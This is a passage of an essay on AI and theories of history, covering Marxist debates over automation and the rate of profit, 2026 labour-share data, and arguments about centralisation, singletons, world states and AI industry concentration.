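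With many goods this is harder to see, because prices change as a new method spreads. Bowles (1981) proves it in *Technical change and the profit rate* by imagining a method that costs exactly as much as the old one at current prices. Adopting this method would not change prices or profits. The real new method uses less of at least one input than the imaginary one, so it must allow a higher rate of profit throughout the economy. The exception is a product that other industries don't need, such as a luxury, where the general rate stays the same. Bowles adds that the theorem doesn't disprove the tendency of profits to fall, since it assumes, among other things, that real wages stay constant.

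Real wages have risen enormously since Marx's time. If hourly pay doubled after farmers adopted the new method, the wages for a unit of corn would be 0.2 and the rate of profit would be 25 percent, lower than before. Profits can therefore fall if workers capture enough of the gains. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) attributes this explanation of falling profits to David Ricardo, the English economist whom Marx was trying to improve on. The explanation doesn't help the argument from automation, because workers whom a machine can replace are in a bad position to demand a raise.

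Some Marxists reject the theorem. Kliman (2005), in *The Okishio Theorem*, points out that it compares two situations with settled prices, whereas real innovation never stops. In his example, output and the use of iron grow by 10 percent a period, while labour grows by 1.2 percent. Each product needs less and less labour, so its price in labour time keeps falling, eventually by 8 percent a period. Owners buy their iron at the old price and sell their output at the new, lower one. The rate of profit rises from 22 to 25 percent by Okishio's method but falls from 22 to 15 percent by Kliman's.

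Kliman's mathematics is correct, and he identifies a real business problem. A company that fills a data centre with expensive chips can lose money if much cheaper ones come out a year later. But his general result depends on measuring profit in labour time, or in money that tracks labour time. If money prices stayed constant, the same owners would report a 25 percent profit, matched by the extra iron and wheat they would have.

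### Can machines create value?

On the farm with no workers, the farmer has 54 percent more corn than before, but the rate of profit is undefined under the labour theory of value. Corn that takes no labour to produce has no value in Marx's sense, so s, c and v are all zero, and s/(c + v) is zero divided by zero.

People often overlook that Marx measures c, as well as s, in labour time, so the rate of profit need not shrink to almost nothing when s does. If one worker were left, earning 0.001 units of corn for each unit produced, both s and c would be tiny in labour time, but the rate of profit, s divided by c + v, would still be just under 54 percent.

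The economist Ian Steedman, in *Robots and Capitalism Comment* (1985), made this point with a hypothetical economy that produces software, hardware and a consumer good. The rate of profit is 13.3 percent when making software takes some labour and wages absorb half of the net product, and it rises to 31.7 percent when no industry needs labour. He concluded that full automation reveals the limit of the labour theory of value but is no evidence of a limit of capitalism.

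Marxists have several replies. The philosopher Chris Arthur (1998), in an email headed *Re: Kliman's Draft EEA paper*, accepted Steedman's numbers but said that they represent "quasi rents", or income from owning temporarily scarce equipment. Ian Wright, in Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), argues that human labour is special because people are inventive and adaptable. Progress in AI could therefore undermine the theory, and Wright accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI would create value.

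Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Wright misreads Marx. Ross sees value as a relation between people in a market. Workers own their ability to work and have to sell it, while a machine, like a slave, is something the owner buys. Ross also argues that competition would eliminate any profit from a robot. If the robot's products sold for more than the robot cost, investors would build more robots until the price fell to that cost.

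But this last argument applies equally to hiring people. If investors kept hiring until prices fell to costs, nobody would profit from workers either. Ross answers that owners control the means of production, so workers have to accept low wages. But that control would also let owners charge for the use of robots. In the farm example, 0.65 units of corn become one unit however many farmers compete, until something else, such as land, runs short. Landowners could then collect much of the surplus, so Arthur may be right about what to call the surplus.

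If value means a relation between owners and wage workers, machines "create no value", but their owners could still make a profit. A Marxist can still define capitalism as a system of wage labour, which full automation would end by definition, but the same families might own the same companies afterwards.

### Collapse

Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist, drew the most direct conclusion in *Late Capitalism* (1972). In a passage that Tessa Morris-Suzuki quotes in "Robots and Capitalism" (1984), he calls automation the "absolute inner limit" of capitalism because it shrinks the total amount of surplus value. He inferred that automation could not spread to the whole economy while capitalism lasted. Morris-Suzuki, whose article Steedman was answering, thought capitalism could put off the problem by extracting surplus value from the people who design software, but she expected machines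 to take over that work too.

The German writer Robert Kurz was gloomier. In *The Collapse of Modernisation* (1991), he treated the fall of the Soviet bloc as an early stage in the breakdown of the whole world economy. Earlier inventions had eliminated jobs, but they also made goods such as cars so much cheaper that rising sales created even more jobs. Kurz believed that microelectronics had ended this pattern, and he did not expect a revolutionary working class to take over after the collapse. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx after Marxism*, similarly describes a "posthuman" process in which automation leaves more and more people living in slums with no role in the economy.

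Kurz was right to focus on whether new demand replaces the lost jobs. So far it has, and the number of people working for wages worldwide has grown by several hundred million since he wrote. If AI can also do the new jobs that demand creates, his prediction could still come true. The result would be mass unemployment, but Okishio and Steedman give good reason to doubt that profits would disappear too.

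### Abundance

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who had also criticised Land, wanted to put the technology to other uses. Their 2013 manifesto, *#Accelerate*, founded left accelerationism. They argued that capitalism now holds technology back, and they pointed to Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s that linked state factories to a central computer by telex. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), they called for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone and an end to the belief that people must earn their living. These are political demands, so Srnicek and Williams don't need to show that history will lead to them.

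Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, relied more on technology in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expected solar power, cultured meat, gene editing and asteroid mining to make energy, food, health care and materials extremely cheap, as the internet had already done for information. He saw this as the world Marx had described in the *Fragment*. His examples are better evidence that costs can fall than that everyone will share the benefits. Copying a film or a medical formula costs almost nothing, but copyright and patents let companies charge a lot for them.

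Liu sees falling wages as a further obstacle. An owner installs a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. When machines put people out of work, those people compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall, so fewer machines are worth buying. A robot that costs $12 an hour replaces someone who earns $15, but not someone desperate enough to accept $10. This could slow automation for a long time, but it can't stop automation if robots keep getting cheaper, because wages can't fall below what workers need to survive.

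### Capitalism without people

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that nothing in Marx's theory requires workers to be human. If AI systems had general intelligence and had to sell their labour to survive, they could create surplus value just as people do, and capitalism could continue without humans.

Ross would call an owned robot a slave, but the robots in this scenario would own themselves and rent out their time. The scenario is odd, because a company would have little reason to free its machines and then pay them wages. Steedman's model reaches a similar outcome without self-owning robots. Owners could keep earning profits from unpaid machines, and most people would be unnecessary as workers and as customers.

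Branko Milanovic, a Serbian-American economist best known for his work on inequality, denies in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026) that this could last. He divides the economy into an automated part and a part where customers still want people to do the work, such as nursing, sport, bartending and really good teaching. He thinks an AI-generated ice skater will never be as popular as a human one. In Marx's theory, competition spreads profit across industries in proportion to the capital invested, so surplus value from the human part can support profits in the automated part.

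Suppose that the automated part has 900 units of capital and no workers, while the human part spends 20 on equipment and 80 on wages and produces 80 of surplus. Total capital is 1,000, so both parts earn a profit of 8 percent, and the automated part gets 72 of the 80 units of surplus. If the human part doubled in size, the rate of profit would rise to about 14.5 percent. But if the human part disappeared, Milanovic says, there would be no surplus to share.

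Steedman refuted that step. Milanovic's second argument doesn't depend on Marx. He asks who will buy what the machines produce if nobody earns wages. Without massive redistribution, he expects demand, and therefore profits, to collapse.

A reader commented on Milanovic's essay that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki had shown how profits could survive. Leaving aside wages and government spending, owners as a group earn what they spend on investment and on themselves. They could sell one another chips, power stations, rockets and mansions. The transition might involve a terrible slump, because a company that makes cheap shoes can't switch to rockets overnight. But such an economy is possible, so a lack of customers doesn't guarantee the end of capitalism. Another reader questioned whether children who grow up with AI performers will still pay extra for human ones. If they won't, Milanovic's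 human sector will shrink as older customers die.

### Do productive forces drive history?

Behind all these endings is Marx's more general claim that technology eventually outgrows the social system around it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the most careful defence of this claim in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He distinguished the productive forces, which include tools, skills and useful knowledge, from the relations of production, which determine who controls them. He then defended two theses:

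1. The productive forces tend to grow throughout history.
2. A society has the relations of production it has because they suit the level of its productive forces and help them to grow.

Cohen supported the first thesis with the modest assumptions that people live in scarcity, are intelligent enough to find ways of reducing it, and are rational enough to use them. He defended the second thesis, which seems to put the effect before the cause, by comparing it to the biological explanation that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Similarly, one might say that Britain made limited liability widely available in 1855 because railways and other large projects needed more money than a few partners could risk.

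The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster objected that biologists can explain by natural selection how useful bones spread, but Cohen had no general account of how useful property relations do. Cohen replied that we can have evidence that something happens because of its effects before we know how. That is true, but his evidence would have to be very good, and the historian Robert Brenner gave reasons to doubt it. Medieval lords could get more from their peasants by force, and peasants grew their own food for security, so neither had much reason to invest in better farming. In Brenner's account, English farming improved after tenants had to compete for leases, so the property relations changed before the productive forces did.

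Brenner's objection is strong against a law that covers all of history, but much weaker against a forecast about AI, because the companies that build AI already compete. Whether people could change those competitive conditions is a separate question that belongs to the wider debate about technological determinism.

Cohen also kept the best idea in the *Fragment*, that rising productivity lets society have more goods or less work. He argued that capitalism is biased towards more output, even when people would be better off with more leisure, because companies can sell goods but not free time. American output per hour has more than quadrupled since the late 1940s, but the standard full-time week is still about 40 hours. Some people may prefer the extra money to shorter hours. Still, Cohen's argument gives a reason to want a different system even if capitalism doesn't collapse.

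### Weak growth, and workers inside the machine

The historian Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2019), doubts that automation has been the main cause of the shortage of good jobs. He is answering writers such as Martin Ford, who warned of an "automated feudalism" in which most people would be superfluous. Benanav agrees that there is too little demand for labour but blames slow economic growth. Too many countries built up manufacturing, so markets became crowded and companies invested less. Services could not make up the difference because their productivity usually grows slowly.

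His argument depends on a simple identity:

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker.

If output grows by 6 percent a year and productivity by 5 percent, employment grows by 1 percent. If output growth then drops to 1 percent and productivity growth to 3 percent, employment shrinks by 2 percent a year. A visitor to a factory would see robots and fewer workers and would probably blame the robots for the job losses, even though technology was improving more slowly than before.

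Benanav's view is a good explanation of the decades before generative AI, when productivity growth in rich countries was mostly disappointing, but it doesn't cover what happens if machines become able to do most service work. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, reports Matthew Cole's criticism that theories like Benanav's replace technological determinism with economic determinism and overlook how dynamic services have become. If AI rather than stagnation is now reducing the demand for labour, productivity growth should speed up as employment weakens, which gives a way to test Benanav's view.

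The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli gives his account of where AI came from in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). He thinks that managers and workers first divide a job into simple steps, and engineers then build machines to perform them. Marx made the same point in the *Fragment*, where he wrote that most machinery develops through the division of labour and not directly from science.

Pasquinelli's best example is the computer. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and dozens of people with little training did the additions and subtractions. The English inventor Charles Babbage later designed his Difference Engine to replace this last group. He also noticed that dividing up a job saves money, because the employer no longer has to pay a skilled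 worker's wage for the easy parts.

Pasquinelli sees modern AI as the same process on a global scale. Thousands of people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the pictures in ImageNet, the collection that AlexNet learned from. Language models learn from what millions of people have written. Pasquinelli's account is an important correction to the idea that intelligence simply grows out of capital, and it strengthens the case for paying those people. But it explains some systems much better than others. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The more AI learns this way, the less its abilities will reflect any existing division of labour.

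Pasquinelli also says that employers tend to automate where labour is expensive and workers resist. If so, strikes and wage agreements help determine which machines companies build, and even a successful strike may lead employers to replace the strikers with machines sooner.

### Jobs, pay and profits in 2026

Evidence about jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and its other findings support that. The Banque de France (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could detect no fall in total employment. In a study reported in November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had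 substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs that AI hardly affects, so a weak economy may explain much of the Canadian decline.

AI replacing junior staff in a few occupations could explain the results of these studies, but so could companies hiring fewer beginners because of high interest rates or because they hired too many people after the pandemic. The studies also provide little evidence about systems that will be far more capable.

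American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

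Most of this decline happened before AI could plausibly have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, uses a different measure, labour's share of nonfarm business income, which fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 but had mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists have also blamed competition from China, weaker unions and the growing power of a few large companies. Part of the change may not reflect higher profits, because gross domestic income includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment, and computers wear out faster than buildings.

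If we count everything that doesn't go to labour as surplus, which overstates it, Phillips's figures for labour's falling share imply that s/v rose from about 0.5 to nearly 0.9. This fits Marx's view that owners gain at workers' expense, but it undermines his argument for a falling rate of profit, which needs s/v to rise slowly or not at all. In the corn economy, a rising s/v kept profits up.

However, a record profit share doesn't mean that the rate of profit is high. If profits are 20 percent of income and capital is worth twice a year's income, the rate of profit is 10 percent. If the profit share rises to 30 percent while capital grows to four times income, the rate drops to 7.5 percent. Heavy investment in data centres makes such a fall a real possibility.

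Scott Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), thinks something like this is happening. He cites $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025 and continuing losses at the leading AI companies, and thinks capital is flowing into AI because profits elsewhere are poor. He admits that he had to infer the rise in capital intensity, because the main AI companies had not published audited accounts. Their losses also show little about profits in general, since much of what they spend is income for their suppliers. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, made a profit of about $73 billion in the year to January 2025.

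## The view that modernity leads to ever more central control

The companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI are among the largest in history, and some writers think that size is what modern history has been producing all along. In their account, who owns the machines matters less than how much a single headquarters can see and command. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

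1. Better records, communication and calculation make central control cheaper.
2. Larger states and firms tend to conquer, buy or outlast smaller ones.
3. Superintelligence will remove the limits that still stop organisations from growing, such as how much one office can keep track of.
4. The modern trend therefore ends in one centre of decision for the whole world.

On this view, central control can grow without anyone wanting a world government. A ministry takes a census to collect taxes, and a chain store tracks its stock to sell more, but both can then manage a larger operation than before.

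### Making the world easier to record

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician, gave an early version of this view in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He thought equality freed people from lords and guilds but left each of them weak and alone, so they turned to the state for help. He feared a mild, fatherly power that would cover society with petty rules. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he argued that the French revolutionaries inherited a centralised administration from the kings and strengthened it.

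The German sociologist Max Weber explained that this kind of administration spreads because trained officials who follow written rules and keep files are faster and more predictable than a king's friends. He compared their advantage to that of machines over handwork. He called the wider process rationalisation, in which calculation replaces custom and personal loyalty. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, extended the idea from offices to everything else in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" for all the methods people adopt because they are the most efficient, and he thought that once such a method exists, people have little choice about using it.

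James C. Scott, an American political scientist, called the crucial step "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials can't tax or conscript people they can't identify, so states imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. But Scott also documented how badly this can go. German foresters in the eighteenth century began replacing mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop did very well, but later ones often did badly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, which kept the soil healthy but didn't appear in their accounts.

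In *Against the Machine* (2025), the English writer Paul Kingsnorth argues that an alliance of state power, money and technology has been cutting people off from place, tradition and religion for centuries, and that AI is its latest stage. He describes well what people have lost. But his "Machine" covers so much of modern life that it is hard to say what evidence would count against his theory.

### A singleton or a world state

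Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the end point a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

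Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long progression from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He suggests two ways the last step could happen. One developer might get so far ahead in AI that it could stop everyone else from catching up. Or people might come to want a singleton, especially after a catastrophe, because only a single agency could end arms races. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. He acknowledges that a bad singleton would be dangerous because no rival could overtake it and its people would have no neighbouring state to flee to.

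His definition is broad enough, though, to include a world in which all advanced cultures had come to share the same basic values, even if they had no common government. This breadth makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also makes it much less relevant to central control, since people who agree about everything important have little need for a central authority.

Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, makes a narrower and bolder claim in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He argues that the world will end up with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, which he guesses will take 100 to 200 years. He sees two forces driving this change. People and groups struggle for recognition, that is, to get others to accept that they have a standing of their own. And because states have no authority above them, they arm against one another, which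 makes war steadily more destructive. States that could destroy each other can't safely ignore demands for recognition, so they gradually form a common identity.

Wendt divides the process into five stages: a mere system of states, a society of states with common rules, a world society, collective security (in which an attack on one is an attack on all), and finally a world state. Each stage is a response to the instability of the one before. He allows for delays and detours but compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it.

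The comparison has the same weakness as John Smart's, because the international system has no ancestors either. "Unless death interrupts it" is also a large exception, since ever deadlier weapons drive the process. The wish for recognition doesn't always bring people together, either. After 1945, colonised peoples demanded to be treated as equals and achieved this by leaving empires. Wendt could reasonably answer that people have to be equals before they can unite freely, but that doesn't show that they will unite. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that human free will leaves very little certain apart from death.

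### Counting states

Some researchers have tried to estimate from the historical record when a world state might form. Robert Carneiro, an American anthropologist, estimated that the world had around 600,000 independent political units some 3,000 years ago, most of them villages and bands. He thought that competition for land made groups absorb or displace each other, much as species do when they compete for the same niche. He extrapolated the decline in the number of political units and projected a single world state around the year 2300.

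That date requires mergers to speed up a lot. If the number of units, which has fallen from 600,000 to about 190 today, kept shrinking by the same average percentage each century, it would reach one only around the year 4000.

The Estonian political scientist Rein Taagepera used a measure that gives large states more weight. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the states' shares of the world's land or people, the effective number of states is

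N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

The effective number of states, N, is 3 for three equal states, but only about 2.7 if one has half the land and the others a quarter each. Taagepera found that N had fallen roughly exponentially over 5,000 years. If this continues, N will reach 1 around the year 3700 measured by land, or 5000 measured by population. Taking the sizes of the largest states into account as well gives a combined estimate of about 4600. He warns that these are projections, not predictions, and the 1,300-year gap between the land and population estimates is a reason for caution.

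Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, coded 289 archaeological traditions from around the world and found the same long trend of increasing political integration. Graber (2006), in *Plunging to Leviathan?*, argues that this trend could continue until the world is unified, without a global war.

This trend reversed over the past century. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the new members, such as Sweden and Japan, were long-established states, but most came out of the European empires, the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia. Taagepera's measure, N, also rose, from about 8 in 1920 to more than 20 today, on a rough calculation by land area that counts each colonial empire as one state.

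A century is a short time in a 5,000-year series, and empires have broken up before. But this was the century of the telephone, the computer and the internet, when central control should have become easier faster than ever. The same technologies helped independence movements organise and helped small countries trade without belonging to an empire. *Global State Formation* offers another explanation, that leading powers in the modern system, unlike ancient empires, rise and fall without conquering the other rich countries. It still expects a global state in the long run, but considers the present system of many states very firmly established.

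### What headquarters can know

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay on prices was also an argument against central planning. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipping agent, for example, may know which vessels are about to sail half empty. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, soon goes out of date, and is often hard to put into words. So Hayek thought the people on the spot should make the decisions.

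In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig accept Hayek's reasoning but think AI is changing the facts. They model a head office and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify that effort, so it depends on what the manager expects to gain. A manager who owns her café can still earn something if she falls out with head office, so she tries harder. But if head office owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort worth more.

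As long as the manager's knowledge stays in her head, she should own the café, because nobody else can run it well without her. Once AI has turned the knowledge into data that head office can own, central ownership is more efficient whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that effort's value, without joint direction, that she could realise on her own. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to make her effort at least 60 percent more valuable.

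With N cafés, of which head office can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

For 100 cafés and the same α, λ has to exceed 2.4 if head office can follow 50 of them, but only 1.2 if it can follow them all. AI therefore helps the centre twice, by making local knowledge portable and by raising K. (Central ownership can sometimes be better even when these conditions fail.)

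There is good evidence that computers have already centralised control of shops. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set the times at which each store mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite, and central managers decided what each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. But retailing is unusually easy to standardise, and no single company is close to controlling the whole market.

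The model also favours the centre by assuming that managers can work with head office but never directly with each other. AI that lets a head office coordinate a hundred cafés should also help a hundred independent cafés share suppliers and sales data, and then λ would no longer measure an advantage that only head office can provide. The paper does discuss other obstacles, including rare situations with little data, delays over long distances, and laws or preferences that keep humans in charge, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these to matter in a shrinking part of the economy.

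Part of Hayek's argument holds however much data a planner has, because some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. In 2006 no database could have shown how many travellers would pay to sleep in a stranger's spare room, because hardly anyone had offered them the chance. A central planner could run such experiments too, but only by letting people try things it considered foolish.

### From many minds to one

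The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued on both sides of the question. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he leans towards a future with many rival AIs. To escape its competitors by improving itself, a system has to double its abilities in much less time than its lead over them. With a three-month lead, a system that doubles every week will be about 8,000 times as capable by the time the next one starts, but one that doubles every six months will be only 1.4 times as capable. Millidge thinks the slower case is more likely, because training a new model takes months and each further improvement has needed much more computing power. He admits that future systems might learn without retraining.

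Weaker AIs could also combine against the leader. Millidge gives the example of multiplayer strategy games, in which a large empire should in theory keep growing until it wins, but in practice the other players see this coming and form an alliance.

Half a year later, in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards*, Millidge (2026) described how the rivals might merge without any of them winning. He argues that looking up an answer usually takes less effort than working one out, and that the stock of known answers keeps growing. He pictures that stock as a sphere, with original thinking only at the surface. When the radius doubles, the surface grows fourfold and the volume eightfold, so a shrinking share of mental work is original, and specialists do most of that original work.

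Humans have a full set of abilities because our ancestors had to survive without a civilisation. Future AIs might not need a full set. If they can exchange thoughts, or whole pieces of their minds, far faster than people can talk, each can specialise and get everything else from the others. A mind might eventually be like a liver cell, which is very good at its job but can't live alone. Only the whole system would then be independent. The speed of light limits how large a mind can be for a given coordination time, and Millidge calculates that one which took minutes or hours to coordinate itself could fill the inner solar system.

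The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does a job itself when organising the work internally costs less than buying it on the market. Millidge points out that communication technology lowers both costs. It could therefore have made firms smaller by making it easier to buy from outsiders, but firms have grown larger. This fits his earlier claim, in *Ultimate limits alignment* (2022), that the size of a state or firm depends on how well it can keep its members working towards common goals. If superintelligence solved that problem, it would remove the main historical limit on size.

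This is probably the best argument for the third premise, but it makes two big assumptions, that the AIs can merge and that nobody with power over them has a strong reason to keep them apart. Competing companies and governments do have such reasons today. Millidge doubts that a preference for independence could forever withstand selection and better ways of making deals. That may be right over thousands of years, but it is little guide to the next fifty.

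Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would not establish central control. Millidge says that firms that cooperate with almost no friction amount to one giant firm. But two such firms can share all their data and still disagree about who gets the profits. Unlike a giant firm, a network of firms has no head office that can settle the dispute or shut one of them down.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also thinks the limits to scale are disappearing. In *Balance of power* (2025), he argues that the largest organisations used to be unable to take over everything because they were clumsy and because their knowledge leaked when employees left and competitors copied their products. Automation makes large organisations less clumsy, since they have fewer people to manage. Meanwhile, companies increasingly sell locked devices and online services, which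 customers can use but can't take apart. Buterin proposes spreading technology deliberately, for example by requiring products to work with those of competitors. He agrees with much of the diagnosis but thinks people can still change the outcome.

### What would hold the winner together

In a companion note, Millidge treats a singleton as a state that the world can enter but not leave. If that is right, and a singleton has a 1 percent chance of forming in any century, the probability that one exists reaches 63 percent after 100 centuries and keeps rising towards certainty. But if every singleton also has a 4 percent chance of breaking up in any century, then in the long run one exists only about a fifth of the time. The singleton hypothesis could still be true, since one would form sooner or later, but it would not be the final state of history.

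Wolf Tivy thinks a singleton would always fall apart. In *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023), he argues that minds and governments are united only for particular purposes and against outside resistance. A power that ruled the world would have no outside enemy, so its armies, agencies and regions would compete with each other. It would also change the world so much that its original values would no longer give clear guidance. Tivy's example is liberty, which Americans found easier to define in the eighteenth century than they do now.

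Roman history partly supports this. Rome destroyed Carthage, its greatest rival, in 146 BC, and within sixty years Roman armies were fighting each other for control of the city. The historian Sallust blamed the loss of a common enemy. The civil wars destroyed the republic and most of its values, but the Roman state ruled the Mediterranean for another four centuries. A government can lose its values to internal conflict long before it loses its dominance, and Bostrom's definition requires only dominance.

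Tivy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. He takes these limits as a sign that stable, unified agents are impossible. That doesn't follow, because something can work reliably without being able to prove that it always will. One of the results he cites, Löb's theorem, even supports the other side, since Mihaly Barasz and colleagues used it in 2014 to show that simple programs can safely cooperate if they can read each other's code.

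A singleton would also have to keep discovering things without competitors. Millidge points to AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*. It trained a league of different players against each other under one central program, which shows that rivalry inside a single system can be useful. But AlphaStar's designers could tell which players were better by seeing who won. A world government would have to support projects that looked bad by its own standards, in case those standards were wrong. It would also need to give the people or AIs running those projects enough freedom to surprise it, but not enough to break away. Millidge leans towards thinking that an advanced singleton could manage this, though he says he is uncertain.

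### Order and divergence

Venkatesh Rao, an American writer on technology and organisations, thinks modernity's centralising phase ended long ago. He calls it the "Modernity Machine" and says it was built between about 1200 and 1600, when bookkeeping, printing and long-distance trade made people and goods easier to count and compare. He had ChatGPT write the last part of his series from the earlier instalments and his notes, and said it had probably done better than he would have.

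In this account, the machine's success created more than it could control. Printing was supposed to stabilize texts, but it also gave readers more books than anyone could reconcile. Towns and markets freed people from their lords, so more people could act on their own plans. From 1600 onwards, a "Divergence Machine" gradually took over, and societies have kept working while agreeing less and less about what they are doing. In *The Divergence Machine II*, Rao describes progress since then as an argument without a final answer, among people such as Spinoza and Leibniz trying to make sense of discoveries that no existing doctrine covered.

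This is a useful correction to Weber and Ellul, who say much more about how bureaucracies impose order than about what people do with their new freedom. But the dates are a problem, because most of the strongest tools of central control, including modern censuses, mass conscription and income tax, came after 1600. In Britain, France and Germany, government spending rose from roughly 15 percent of national income in 1913 to around half today. Beliefs and ways of life have diverged over the same period that states learned to tax and track nearly everyone. The two trends are compatible, because states can track and tax people's incomes without controlling their beliefs.

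### How concentrated is AI?

The AI industry gives some support to both sides. The evidence for centralisation is that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, and few organisations can afford the enormous data centres needed to train such models. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the largest one in operation, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts of IT power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor generates.

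But the best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, are only some months behind. Most of the knowledge that goes into a model leaks in the way Buterin describes, through published research, departing employees and the models' own answers. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't take them back or decide who uses them. So even if a handful of laboratories lead, thousands of organisations could run capable systems that no laboratory controls.

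That second world partly depends on the first. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese developers had trained models on the outputs of stronger American ones. An American official called this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If the leaders stopped selling access to their best models, or governments cut off access to the chips, the followers could fall much further behind.

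A gap of some months matters more the faster the leaders improve. At today's pace, people without access to the best model can soon use one nearly as good. If AI systems came to do AI research on their own and their abilities doubled every week, the same gap could allow one laboratory, or the government that controlled it, to leave the others unable to catch up.

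## Does history have a measurable direction?

The researchers who project a single world state measure only the number or size of states. Peter Turchin, a Russian-American scientist who studies history statistically, wanted to measure many features of societies at once. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) uses Seshat, a databank of coded facts about past societies that research assistants compile with the help of historians and archaeologists.

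The team divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, one where centralised government appeared early, one where it appeared late, and one in between. For each century from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900, they identified the society that controlled each area. This gave them 414 societies, from independent villages to empires. They coded 51 variables, such as whether a society had professional judges, and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, record-keeping, types of text and money.

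They then used principal component analysis, which finds the single score that best captures how cases differ. If pupils who do well in maths also tend to do well in French and history, one overall mark can summarise most of a school report. In the Seshat data, one score captured 77.2 percent of the variation in the nine characteristics. Societies with large populations also tended to have officials, writing, roads and money.

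This might be true only of Europe and its neighbours, so Turchin and colleagues left out one region at a time and used the others to predict it. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The typical score was 0.91 for North America, whose early states developed without contact with Eurasia, but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Both results come from about ten societies. Across all regions, the scores ranged from 0.53 for money and government to 0.84 for population.

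This is good evidence that the parts of a complex society vary together along one dimension, but it doesn't show that societies move along it in one direction. The analysis that produced the 77.2 percent doesn't use dates, so the figure would be the same if history had run backwards, with empires gradually breaking up into villages.

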